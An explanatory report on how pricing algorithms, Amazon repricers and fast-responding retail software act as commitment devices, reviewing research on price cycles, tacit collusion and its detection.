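# What deployed pricing and negotiation algorithms reveal about automated commitment

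## What counts as a commitment when a program sets the price or makes the offer?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices from data on demand, costs or competitors' prices. Airlines were early users, and online shops, petrol stations, hotels and ride-hailing firms now use them too. Related software bids in auctions or negotiates contracts. In each case a person or firm (the principal) hands a decision to a program. The same instructions then determine every price or offer for hours or months, whatever competitors and customers do.

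To make a commitment, a party must give up the freedom to choose differently later, or ensure that using that freedom would leave itself worse off, in a way that can change what others do. Economists studied the effects of such commitments long before software made them easy to make. An automated commitment holds because a program carries out a rule that its owner seldom revises. A commitment is early if a party makes it before the other side has acted or committed itself.

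### Why giving up a choice can pay

Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they do not. While both can keep talking, nothing in the situation determines the split. Each knows the other would rather take $1 than nothing, so neither can easily convince the other that they will hold out for $9. Now suppose one of them can only send a single final demand and cannot hear a reply. She demands $9, which leaves the other person to choose between $1 and nothing. Unless he refuses out of spite, he takes the $1, and she gets more money because she has fewer options.

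Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, which is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price he would accept. The seller would accept as little as $16,000, so both gain from a sale at any price between those two figures, which is the bargaining range. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, he has to sell at $16,000 or lose the sale.

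Schelling also saw how the tactic can fail. The seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller may also have bound himself never to accept less than $19,000. If the two bargain by letter and their binding letters cross in the post, there is no sale, although both wanted one. Because going first is an advantage, each side also has a reason to hurry, which *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay, calls a commitment race.

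### Competitive and collusive prices

Sellers who compete for the same customers face a related problem. Suppose two shops sell similar goods and have no costs. A shop that charges *p* dollars while its rival charges *q* sells 30 − 2*p* + *q* items a day, so its daily profit is *p*(30 − 2*p* + *q*). Its best reply to the rival's price is (30 + *q*)/4. If both shops choose at once, their prices are best replies to each other only when both charge $10. This is the competitive, or Bertrand-Nash, price, at which neither shop gains by changing its own price alone. If both charge the same price *p*, each earns *p*(30 − *p*), which is largest at $15. This collusive price maximises the shops' joint profit. Any price above $10 is called supracompetitive.

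| Situation | Prices | Daily profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops choose at once | $10 and $10 | $200 and $200 |
| One shop leads, the other follows | $10.71 and $10.18 | $201 and $207 |
| Both charge the collusive price | $15 and $15 | $225 and $225 |
| One shop undercuts the collusive price | $15 and $12 | $180 and $252 |

The leader is the shop that sets its price first, and the follower is the shop that sees that price and then responds. In the $10 split, the first mover got almost all the money. Here the leader gains about $1 a day and the follower gains $7, because the leader's higher price lets the follower raise its own price and still charge slightly less. Committing early can therefore raise everyone's prices while benefiting the follower more than the leader.

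### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment changes what others do only if it lasts, the other side can observe or infer it, and the party that made it loses something by revising it.

A manager who sets prices by hand can reconsider the strategy at every price change, so economists have doubted that people can stick to a pricing strategy once it becomes unprofitable. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a study of five large American online retailers, argued that a program removes this difficulty for a while because its owner updates it less often than it updates prices. Between the owner's updates, a fixed set of instructions governs every price change. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, likewise treat deploying an algorithm as a commitment, at least in the short term.

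The difficulty of changing a pricing rule is less clear. Schelling imagined a purchasing agent whose directors had authorised $16,000 and could not meet again for months. Most owners of pricing software can log in and change the rule. It usually stays in place through inertia, because systems are old, staff time is scarce and there are several thousand products to look after. Brown and MacKay accordingly call the commitment short-run, and in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) they describe it as imperfect.

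Software most often falls short as a commitment because the other side can't see how it works. Schelling called commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A rival can see the prices on a website but rarely the code behind them, and *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, describes current pricing algorithms as opaque.

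Theorists disagree about how much imperfect observation weakens a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached a similar result for a follower who must pay a small cost to look. But van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised choices. If players may randomise and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's in the laboratory, with signals of varying quality, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

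A commitment that the other side observes imperfectly probably keeps much of its effect, then, but the same isn't true of a hidden ability to commit. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) analyses a party that offers a contract and privately knows how tempted it will be to break it. Under a standard restriction on what the other side may infer from an unexpected offer, every such party gets the same payoff as the least reliable one. For example, a borrower with large assets that lenders cannot see does no better than the borrower with the smallest assets.

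A rival may still learn a rule from its effects. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, point out that a seller can try each possible price once and observe the response. With twenty possible prices, twenty trials reveal the whole rule, and they cost almost nothing when the program responds within seconds. The argument assumes that the rule depends only on the rival's current price, which would not be true of many real programs. An investigator with access to the code has an easier task. Harrington, in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, notes that a program's strategy is written down, whereas outsiders can hardly know a human manager's strategy.

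### Fixed stances and responsive rules

A pricing rule can stay the same while the price it produces keeps changing. Lamba and Zhuk define a pricing algorithm as a function from the rival's price to one's own. If only $10 and $15 are possible, there are four such functions: always charge $10, always charge $15, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. The first two are fixed stances, since the price does not depend on the rival's, while the last two are responsive rules. With three possible prices there are 27 functions, and with four there are 256.

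A fixed stance and a responsive rule give the other side very different incentives. In the example of the two shops, a shop whose rival always charges $10 can do no better than charge $10 itself. A shop whose rival copies its price in effect sets the price for both, and does best at $15. A rule of always undercutting by one cent has almost the same effect, even though it sounds fiercely competitive, because the other shop can no longer get below its rival by cutting its price and so has little reason to cut. In an illustration from Brookings, a program that always undercuts its rival by $3 raises prices from a competitive $15 to $17 for the program and $20 for the rival.

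Lamba and Zhuk prove that, with standard profit functions and two possible prices, the market must end up at the high price. Suppose one seller always charges the competitive price and the other switches to copying its rival's price. Nothing changes at first. When the first seller next gets a chance to revise its rule, its best choice is to copy as well and to open at the high price, and both prices then stay there. The model assumes that owners understand each other's rules and plan ahead.

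Responsive rules can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon retailers that used repricers, programs that change a seller's prices automatically according to a rule. One retailer set its price for a book at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first retailer's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the price rose to nearly $24 million without any change to either rule. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would reach about the same price after 55 rounds.

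### How to recognise each in practice

Evidence of early commitment should include dates showing that the rule was running before the other side chose. It should also show that the other side knew of the rule or had learned it, and chose differently as a result. Buying software is weak evidence by itself, since firms also buy it to save labour. A firm may also move first out of habit rather than strategy, as when a shop that has always repriced on Sundays moves before a rival that reprices on Mondays.

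A fixed stance can be identified when the other side moves and the price or demand stays the same, even though changing it would have been profitable. Brown and MacKay's method helps to separate real responses from coincidences. They compared weeks in which a slow retailer changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. Fast retailers made extra price changes in the days after the slow one moved, but not in the days before, which suggests a responsive rule rather than a cost increase that hit everyone. When a retailer doesn't react, the reason is often outdated technology rather than commitment. Some retailers still use systems designed for physical shops, and one in the sample changed fewer than 1% of its prices on an average day. In bargaining, a refusal may also reflect necessity. A seller with costs of $8 who refuses $7 has made no commitment, because the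 sale would lose money. Telling firmness from necessity requires knowing the reservation price, which researchers can assign in an experiment but can seldom learn from field data.

Tacit coordination, in which firms or agents reach a jointly profitable outcome without communicating or agreeing, is the hardest to establish. Explicit collusion involves communication or agreement. The difference matters in American law, which forbids agreements not to compete, and courts usually look for evidence that firms communicated. Economists look at conduct instead. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment, in which rivals respond to high prices today by charging high prices tomorrow and retaliate against a price cut. High prices alone are not collusion, since a government price floor could also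 produce them.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, turn this idea into three tests for learning programs:

- When one program starts to compete hard, the others should lower their prices for a time and then return to the old level.
- High prices should fade if the programs learn with little memory and little weight on future profit.
- Undercutting should pay at first and lose money later, once the others respond.

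In the two-shop example, the shop that cuts its price from $15 to $12 gains $27 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival cuts to $10.50, it is choosing its most profitable reply, as any competitor would. A cut to $5 lowers the rival's own profit from about $220 to $160 and makes sense only as punishment to deter future cuts. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argues that only punishment that is costly to the punisher, as this is, is strong evidence of an attempt to collude.

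That standard may be too narrow. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can approach the monopoly level without any threat. One seller uses a learning program that, over time, earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution that does not depend on its rival's prices, and both earn a substantial share of monopoly profit. The absence of punishment therefore does not rule out tacit coordination, though evidence of punishment strengthens the case for it.

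Shared costs are the most common innocent explanation for prices that move together, because a rise in wholesale prices lifts every shop's price at once. Better demand forecasts are another. Lamba and Zhuk cite a model of Harrington's in which sellers hand pricing to the same outside firm, and prices follow demand more closely without any loss of competition. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two short-sighted firms that have no way to collude, yet their prices repeatedly drift up to collusive levels. Coordination can also go undetected. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that a test of one bidder's price levels can miss it completely if the bidders coordinate how their bids move together but leave each bidder's own spread of bids looking competitive.

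### Grades of evidence

Field evidence comes from systems in commercial use, such as the 3.6 million hourly prices that Brown and MacKay collected. Only this evidence can show that something already happens, though the researcher rarely sees the code, the costs or the reasons for adopting the software. Pilots use a program on actual deals for a limited time, so the researcher knows when the program started but not whether its effect lasts. Laboratory experiments let the researcher assign reservation prices and control what each participant sees, but the sums at stake are usually small.

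Simulations give researchers the most control, but their results need the most caution. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou can wipe a program's memory and run the market again, which nobody can do with a real power exchange, but their market has four generators on a seven-node network. Dorner objected in 2021 that simple simulated markets suit simple algorithms and leave out many of the problems that real deployment brings. With mathematical models like Lamba and Zhuk's, researchers can prove what follows from their assumptions, but they need data to show whether a given market meets them.

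## How do repricers tie marketplace sellers to a rule?

Thousands of small sellers on online marketplaces set their prices with software that offers only a few rules. The most detailed evidence comes from Amazon. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses the records of a company that reprices products for Amazon sellers. The records contain about 1.3 billion price-change notices for some 860,000 products from August 2018 to March 2020, and show which rule the company's clients had switched on and when.

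### How a seller hands over a price

Amazon puts all offers for an identical product on one page and gives one of them the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button. About 83% of purchases go through it. The cheapest offer usually wins, but *Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022), a study of hundreds of thousands of products, found that Amazon also gives substantial priority to its own retail business and its own fulfilment service. Sellers without the Buy Box get few orders, so a one-cent difference in price can matter a great deal.

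Delegating a price takes four steps:

1. The seller gives a repricing company access to its Amazon account, picks a rule for each product and enters a minimum and a maximum price.
2. Whenever an offer on the product page changes, Amazon notifies the repricer within seconds. The notice lists the twenty cheapest offers, including shipping, and shows which one holds the Buy Box.
3. The repricer applies the rule to these figures and calculates a new price.
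4. It sends the new price to Amazon, and Amazon then notifies the repricers of the other sellers on the page.

The seller makes a decision only in the first step. After that, price changes cost nothing extra. The service costs the average seller about 0.04% of revenue, compared with the 0.7% that American supermarkets spent on changing prices in 1992. In Musolff's data, the median price lasted about 17 minutes, the typical change was two cents, and 78% of changes were cuts.

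### What the menus allow

Most repricers offer two kinds of rule. An undercutting rule sets the price slightly below that of the cheapest relevant rival, but never below the seller's minimum. A resetting rule also undercuts, but jumps to the seller's maximum once the price reaches the minimum. Both are responsive rules, although the minimum works as a fixed stance when a rival goes below it.

Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes a commercial repricer that requires a minimum and a maximum price in every rule. The seller must also choose whether it stays at the minimum or returns to the maximum. Hartzell (2025), in *Essays on Economic Design*, found much the same choices in Amazon's free tool and in third-party tools. Sellers can also keep their price a set amount above a rival's, which makes sense if they can win the Buy Box at a higher price.

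The advertising suggests more variety. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) surveyed 185 repricers from 130 firms, based on the firms' own descriptions in October 2021. The firms advertised about 55% of the repricers as using AI and 27% as self-learning, but only ten as based on game theory. One firm called its resetting rule an "oscillate" strategy. One firm let small shops reprice up to 20 products for free, and the cheapest repricer with a fee in euros cost a small shop €20 a month. Repricers advertised as AI or self-learning cost, on average, several times as much as the rest. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check the firms' claims and suspected that some were exaggerated.

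Bramante and three co-authors tested a commercial "AI" repricer with real goods on an online marketplace. They opened two seller accounts and had the repricer compete with a simple undercutting rule, with prices limited to between 2.00 and 2.65. Over a day and a half, the repricer held the featured position less than half the time. A learning program that the researchers wrote did better against the same rule. The trial was short and covered only one commercial repricer, which may have needed longer to learn or may have been optimizing for longer-term profit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that software sold as AI does anything more sophisticated than undercutting.

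Repricers were already common on popular products a decade ago. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, could not see sellers' code, so they looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked other prices on the page. They found more than 500, a figure Lawrance (2017) repeated to competition lawyers in *How can competition authorities react to the antitrust threats of pricing algorithms?*. The sellers they found were only about 2.4% of all sellers, but they were active on roughly a third of the best-selling products. Calzolari and Hanspach expect the share of prices set by repricers to have grown considerably since then.

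A maximum price matters because it can stop repricers from driving each other's prices up indefinitely. The two programs that raised the price of a biology book to nearly $24 million in 2011 evidently had no sensible maximum. One of them set its price just below its rival's, so it followed the rival up just as it would have followed it down. If the book had started at $50, a $100 limit on either program would have ended the climb within four rounds.

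### Raising the price so that a rival follows

An undercutting rule works well against sellers who set prices by hand and seldom change them. But when two competing sellers both use such a rule, their programs undercut each other in turn until one reaches its minimum price. Each seller then has a reason to lower its minimum, and in theory they end up selling at cost.

Resetting lets a seller escape low prices by using the rival's own rule. The seller briefly gives up the Buy Box by raising its price to its maximum. Because the cheapest competing offer is now much higher, the rival's program raises its price to just below it. Both sellers then charge more without having sent each other a message.

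The best time for a seller to reset its price upward is at night, when losing the Buy Box means losing few sales. Musolff found that in price cycles lasting about a day, nearly all resets came between 1 and 9 a.m. Chicago time, most of them around 4 a.m. RepricerExpress, a repricing company, advertised an overnight reset to the maximum price, saying it can "help drive prices back up across all competition". At least some repricing companies therefore understood the effect on rivals' prices and used it as a selling point.

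For one running shoe in the data, a third-party seller using the repricer competed with Amazon itself. The seller kept undercutting Amazon, and Amazon matched each cut, which was enough to win back the Buy Box because Amazon won it when prices were equal. When the price reached the bottom of its range, Amazon raised it and the seller soon followed. A full cycle took about 100 minutes and moved the price by only ten cents. Each side took three to four minutes on average to react, and the third-party seller held the Buy Box 52% of the time.

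At the average price in the cycle, the third-party seller's margin was 35%, or about $34 a pair, even though two sellers of an identical shoe who can undercut each other within minutes should earn very little. This is a single example that Musolff chose as an illustration, and we can't tell from prices alone whether Amazon raised its price because it expected the other seller to follow. The Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Amazon raised prices for that reason through another program, Project Nessie, in a lawsuit that UCLA Anderson Review describes.

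A seller that always follows a rival's price may do worse than it could. In another of Bramante's trials, one program cut its price by an extra cent each time, to stay ahead of the undercutter's next move, and raised it again whenever it hit the minimum. That program held the featured position about 86% of the time. The undercutting seller would have done better to stay at its minimum and ignore the increases, but its rule committed it to following them.

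Amazon also limits how high a reset can go. It keeps offers it classes as significantly too expensive out of the Buy Box, according to *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, an analysis of a German investigation. In February 2026, Germany's Federal Cartel Office issued a preliminary decision that Amazon must end or change this practice within nine months.

### What happened to prices

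Musolff measured how repricers affect prices with an event study, which follows the same offers before and after a seller switches the repricer on. The study covers about 27,000 offers and controls for lasting differences between offers and for changes that affect all of them on a given date. Sellers who adopted the repricer cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

The online appendix gives daily changes relative to three days before activation. The price figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes.

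| Days after activation | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% | 0% | +6 points |
| 5 | −9% | −1% | +10 points |
| 15 | −13% | −5% | +11 points |
| 30 | −15% | −6% | +10 points |
| 60 | −17% | −10% | +9 points |

The Buy Box price barely moves on the first day a repricer is active, probably because the repricer cuts the seller's price only as much as it needs to win. The market price falls over the following weeks, which suggests that rivals respond. Prices show almost no trend in the two weeks before activation, so these sellers probably weren't already cutting their prices.

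It is less clear that the sellers themselves gained. Musolff could observe sales and costs for about 4,000 of the offers, and for these both sales and profits fell after activation. The sellers who report their costs are probably more sophisticated than most, and Musolff warns against generalising from them.

Resetting had the opposite effect on prices. Musolff found that when a seller adopted it in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. A serious competitor is one whose price is not usually far above the resetting seller's. The rise in competitors' prices is the important result here because it shows that one seller's choice of rule changed what others charged. The records do not show whether those competitors knew of the rule, but a program that undercuts the cheapest offer will raise its price when that offer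 rises, even if its owner hasn't noticed the increase.

### Edgeworth cycles

A price that falls in small steps and then jumps back up follows an Edgeworth cycle. Economists have found such cycles in many petrol markets and in auctions for online advertising. In the standard model, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1988), two firms take turns setting prices and choose afresh each time. They undercut each other until prices are low, and then one cuts its price to cost. Each firm then wants the other to bear the loss of raising its price first, so on its turn it chooses at random whether to raise its price or wait.

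The menus in sellers' repricing software have no option to raise a price with a certain probability or to drop straight to cost when the price gets low enough. Musolff therefore models an equilibrium in delegated strategies. Each seller has either an undercutting or a resetting rule and chooses only the minimum price and, for a resetting rule, the maximum. The software then sets every price, and in equilibrium neither seller could earn more by changing its own settings.

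In one of Musolff's examples, two sellers with no costs take turns changing their prices in whole dollars. The cheaper one sells 20 − *p* items at a price of *p* dollars, and the other sells nothing. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 per turn. In equilibrium, the resetting seller chooses a minimum of $4 and a maximum of $16, and the undercutter sets a minimum of $0. When the undercutter cuts to $5, the resetting seller would have to go to $4 to undercut that, and it jumps to $16 instead. The cycle repeats every twelve turns.

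| Turn | Price change | Seller that makes the sale | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resetter goes to $16 | Undercutter, at $5 | $75 |
| 2 | Undercutter goes to $15 | Undercutter, at $15 | $75 |
| 3 | Resetter goes to $14 | Resetter, at $14 | $84 |
| 7 | Resetter goes to $10 | Resetter, at $10 | $100 |
| 11 | Resetter goes to $6 | Resetter, at $6 | $84 |
| 12 | Undercutter goes to $5 | Undercutter, at $5 | $75 |

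Together the sellers earn an average of $88.75 per turn, nearly 89% of the monopoly profit. In the Maskin-Tirole equilibrium for the same market, they would earn about half of the monopoly profit. The undercutter gets $50 of the $89 and the resetter $38, because the resetter bears the cost of each increase. In the two-shop example, too, the seller that raises the price gains less than the one that follows.

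The prices from $15 down to $5 average exactly $10, the monopoly price. Musolff proves a general version of this for small price steps and a profit curve symmetric around the monopoly price. The resetter starts well above $10 because it loses sales at each reset, and a higher start postpones the next one. It doesn't start even higher, or let the price fall further, because too many sales would take place far from the most profitable price. If it waited to reset until the undercutter reached $3, its average profit would fall from $38.33 to $37.43.

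The undercutter's low minimum helps keep the cycle going. If its minimum were $4, the resetter could charge $3 permanently, which the undercutter's program would never match, and earn $51 per turn. A minimum of $0 rules this out by committing the undercutter to follow the price all the way down, which gives the resetter a reason to raise it again.

Delegated rules also explain the observed price cycles better. In the running-shoe example, the price never stayed at cost while each seller waited for the other to raise it, and the same seller led every increase. Resets at a fixed hour are hard to explain if sellers decide afresh each time whether to raise the price. Hartzell, with newer data, likewise found no sign of sellers choosing at random.

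### How far the model reaches

The cycle occurs only when an undercutter is paired with a resetter. Two undercutters have only one equilibrium, which is to sell at cost. The same is true of two resetters when price steps are small, because each could gain by undercutting the other's minimum, and sellers cannot use the menus to punish this. If half of all sellers undercut, half reset and pairs form at random, half the pairs will cycle. The average market-wide price then lies midway between cost and the monopoly price, and any other mix of the two rules gives a lower average. Even so, Musolff concludes that prices could rise significantly if sellers keep switching to resetting and the software does not change.

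Extra sellers can also break the price cycle. If two undercutters sell on the same page, each follows the other's low price, and neither raises its price when the resetter does. Cycles can still occur in simulations with two resetters and one undercutter. If customers barely respond to a small price difference, a seller does better without cycles, holding a steady price near the monopoly level and letting its rival undercut it. Customers are unlikely to be that unresponsive on Amazon, where a seller loses more than half its demand from the Buy Box when a rival cuts its price by 1%.

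Cycling was relatively rare in Musolff's data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using a repricer. The appendix's test requires at least four cycles in a row with seven or more steps each, which is strict enough to miss some real cycles. By that test, exactly one offer on a page was cycling 1.49% of the time. A cycle needs two participants, so some of these cases are probably noise or involve a second seller whom the test missed.

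Hartzell found many more cycles in Amazon data from 2018 to 2022, but looked for them where they were likely. Days when a product's Buy Box price varied a lot and the Buy Box changed hands at least six times had an average of 1.2 complete cycles. Hartzell also defined cycles more loosely. The two studies therefore don't necessarily disagree about how common cycling is.

Musolff and Hartzell disagree about how far above cost prices are during the cycles. In Musolff's model, prices start rising again while they are still well above cost. For the one seller whose costs Hartzell knew, the lowest Buy Box price was on average only $0.32 above cost, and the average markup was about 9%. Hartzell also found no general pattern of night-time resets. Most of the sellers competing for the Buy Box set both a minimum and a maximum price, and Musolff's model predicts prices near cost when both sellers reset.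 The evidence that resetting raises rivals' prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises them to the monopoly level.

*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021) also found that the effect of pricing software depends on who else is selling. The study followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed and the number of sellers was moderate. When there were many sellers, algorithmic sellers competed fiercely and lowered the Buy Box price. They also won the Buy Box more often than other sellers, so customers were more likely to pay the prices their software set. Calzolari and Hanspach read the published version of the study (Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, 2024) as suggesting that more than half of Bol.com's sellers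 use pricing algorithms.

Wieting and Sapi consider the high prices consistent with collusion, and they found several price patterns that economists often associate with it. However, they had to infer which sellers used algorithms, without records like Musolff's of which rule each client had switched on. They also found lower prices where the only seller of a product used an algorithm. They attribute this to managers with many products being unable to adjust each price by hand, which leaves some prices higher than even a monopolist would want.

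## Can one fast pricing program push a rival's prices up?

Sellers who share an Amazon product page learn of each other's price changes within seconds. Large retailers with their own websites are less evenly matched in speed, because some can change a price at any hour and others only once a week. Brown and MacKay studied how this difference affects prices, first with retailer data in a 2023 paper and then with a mathematical model in 2025. In the model, a fast firm leads a slower rival to charge more without any agreement between them.

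### Fast and slow retailers

For the first paper, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drug from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They call the retailers A to E and do not reveal which is which.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Price of the same product compared with A |
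|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Daily, between 3 and 6 a.m. | 1% | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

In the 72 hours after D changed the price of a product, A made 0.8 more changes to its own price for that product than its usual 5.7, and B made 0.3 more than its usual 0.9. Both reacted about as strongly to E, while C showed no reaction to D or E.

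The responses took two or three days to appear, which is slow for retailers that can reprice within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the fast retailers may need this time to collect and process rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay's regressions count price changes but not their direction, so they don't show what rule the programs follow.

Brown and MacKay attribute the price gaps to differences in how quickly retailers can react. A fast retailer will usually undercut whatever price a slow rival has posted. The slow rival expects this, so it has less reason to cut its own price and keeps it higher. The slow retailer leads and the fast one follows, and both charge more than they would if they set prices at the same time.

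Higher delivery costs at the slow retailers could also explain the gaps. To test this, Brown and MacKay compared packs that differed only in the number of tablets. This let them separate the part of the price that rises with the number of tablets from a fixed part, which should include the cost of shipping. Differences in the fixed part did not account for most of the gaps. Still, the retailers may attract different kinds of customers, and five retailers are too few to separate the effect of speed from that of their other differences.

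Brown and MacKay also fitted a model of demand to the data and simulated a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. Compared with that market, unequal pricing speed raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, by 4%. The accuracy of these figures depends on the model, because nobody observed these retailers before and after a change in speed.

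### A rule that rewards a high price

In the simplest version of the 2023 model, the fast firm just picks its most profitable reply each time. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, it can also bind itself to a rule for many periods. A period is the time between two chances for the slow firm to change its price. Two numbers describe the fast firm's technology:

- The speed advantage, α, is the share of each period that remains once the fast firm has responded to its rival's price. If the fast firm can reprice every 15 minutes and the slow one every hour, α is 0.75. At 0 both firms choose at once, and at 1 the response is instant.
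- The commitment term, βγ, is the product of two quantities. The first, β, is how much the fast firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. The second, γ, is the probability that its rule still binds it when the next period starts. If the rival reprices daily and the fast firm rewrites its program about once a month, γ is about 0.97.

The fast firm picks a target price for itself and another for its rival. At the start of each period, its program charges its own target price. If the rival has charged the target set for it, the program keeps that price. Otherwise, the program switches to the most profitable price given what the rival is charging.

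This punishment is too mild to meet Dorner's standard for strong evidence of collusion, because it costs the punisher nothing.

The rival cares only about its profit in the current period, which rules out ordinary collusion because the rival has no interest in future cooperation. It will charge its target price only if no other price earns more. For every other price *p*, this condition must hold:

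rival's profit at the target prices ≥ (1 − α) × its profit from *p* before the program responds + α × its profit from *p* afterwards

Economists call this an incentive constraint. The fast firm chooses the pair of target prices that earns it the most while satisfying the constraint. Brown and MacKay have reworded the paper's abstract since the July 2025 version. In the current abstract, they describe the commitment as "a persistent rule" and report the same main results.

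### The example in numbers

Suppose neither firm has any costs, and a firm that charges *p* while the other charges *q* sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units. Its most profitable price is then (2 + *q*)/3. The competitive price is 1.00, since (2 + 1)/3 = 1, and the collusive price is 2.00.

| Situation | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
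| Commitment without speed (the firm leads) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed without commitment (the firm follows) | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Full speed and full commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the fast firm has full speed and commitment, its rival charges more than the collusive price but earns hardly more than it would under competition. The fast firm earns more than its share of the profits from collusion. Customers are slightly worse off than under collusion, and buy 0.98 units in total, compared with 1.00 under collusion and 1.50 under competition.

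If the fast firm's price stayed at 1.93, the rival would cut its own price to 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the fast firm's program responds at once, so the rival has to judge each price by what it would earn after the response.

| Rival's price | Program's response | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 (target) | 1.93 | 0.76 |
| 2.14 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
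| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Cutting its price one cent below the target costs the rival about three-quarters of its profit. At any other price *p*, the rival earns *p*(4/3 − 7*p*/12), which peaks at 16/21, or about 0.762, when the price is 8/7, or about 1.14. The fast firm sets the targets so that the rival earns exactly the same profit by complying. The rival therefore can't gain by deviating, but it can move to 1.14 without losing anything. To give it a reason to comply, the fast firm would have to offer slightly better terms, for example by raising its own target price a little.

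### Why a quick response is worth more than the first move

Commitment alone adds about 0.01 to the fast firm's competitive profit of 0.75, and speed alone adds 0.07. Together they add 0.46, or 61%.

If a firm only commits to a high price, its rival can easily undercut it and gains more than the firm does, as in the example of the two shops.

A fast firm without commitment can punish a rival's low prices but cannot credibly promise to reward high ones. If the rival charged 2.15, the fast firm would do best to cut its own price to 1.38, which would earn it 1.44 instead of 1.21. The rival knows this, so it never charges that much. Commitment solves this by preventing the fast firm from undercutting a rival that has raised its price.

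Committing to a fixed price helps a competing seller much less than committing to a fixed demand helps a bargainer in Schelling's account. The seller gains more by committing to a rule for responding to its rival's price. That rule must be in place before the rival sets its price, but in the model, a firm that charges a price first and then waits for a reply does badly.

Other punishments also work. If the program responds by cutting its price to cost, the fast firm can demand even higher prices. If the program instantly matches the rival's price, both firms end up at 2.00 no matter how weak the commitment is, for the same reason as when one of the two shops copies the other. A strongly committed fast firm would rather undercut its rival than match it, because it then earns 1.21 instead of 1.00.

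### A rival that watches only its own profit

The argument so far assumes that the rival understands the rule, which is a strong assumption because the rival cannot see the code. Trial and error would probably not reveal the target price either. A rival that raised its price gradually from 1.00 would see its profit peak at 1.14 and then fall, so it would stop there and never discover that 2.15 is also profitable.

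Brown and MacKay therefore consider a simpler rule, under which the fast firm always charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. If the fast firm responds instantly, the most profitable fraction in the example is 12/13, so the program undercuts the rival by about 8%.

The rival in this version does not need to know that it has a competitor. It compares the profits from its last two prices and moves its price in the direction that earned more. Economists call this gradient learning, and many online retailers run price experiments that work in a similar way. If both firms learned like this and set prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price of 1.00.

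Suppose the rival starts at 1.00. The fast firm's program charges 0.92, and the rival earns 0.71. The rival then tries 1.20. If the fast firm's price had stayed at 0.92, the rival's profit would have fallen to 0.67 and it would have lowered its price again. But the program raises the fast firm's price to 1.11, and the rival's profit rises to 0.78. To the rival, it looks as if customers don't mind higher prices much, so it keeps raising its price. It stops at 1.73, with the fast firm at 1.60. The fast firm then earns 1.07 and the rival 0.87, both more than they would earn under competition.

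The fast firm does not need to find the ideal fraction. If it undercuts by 5% instead of 8%, it earns 1.06, and even with a 20% undercut it earns 0.98. Undercutting by a percentage is a common pricing rule, so a firm could raise a rival's price without intending to, provided that its program follows the rival's price up as readily as down.

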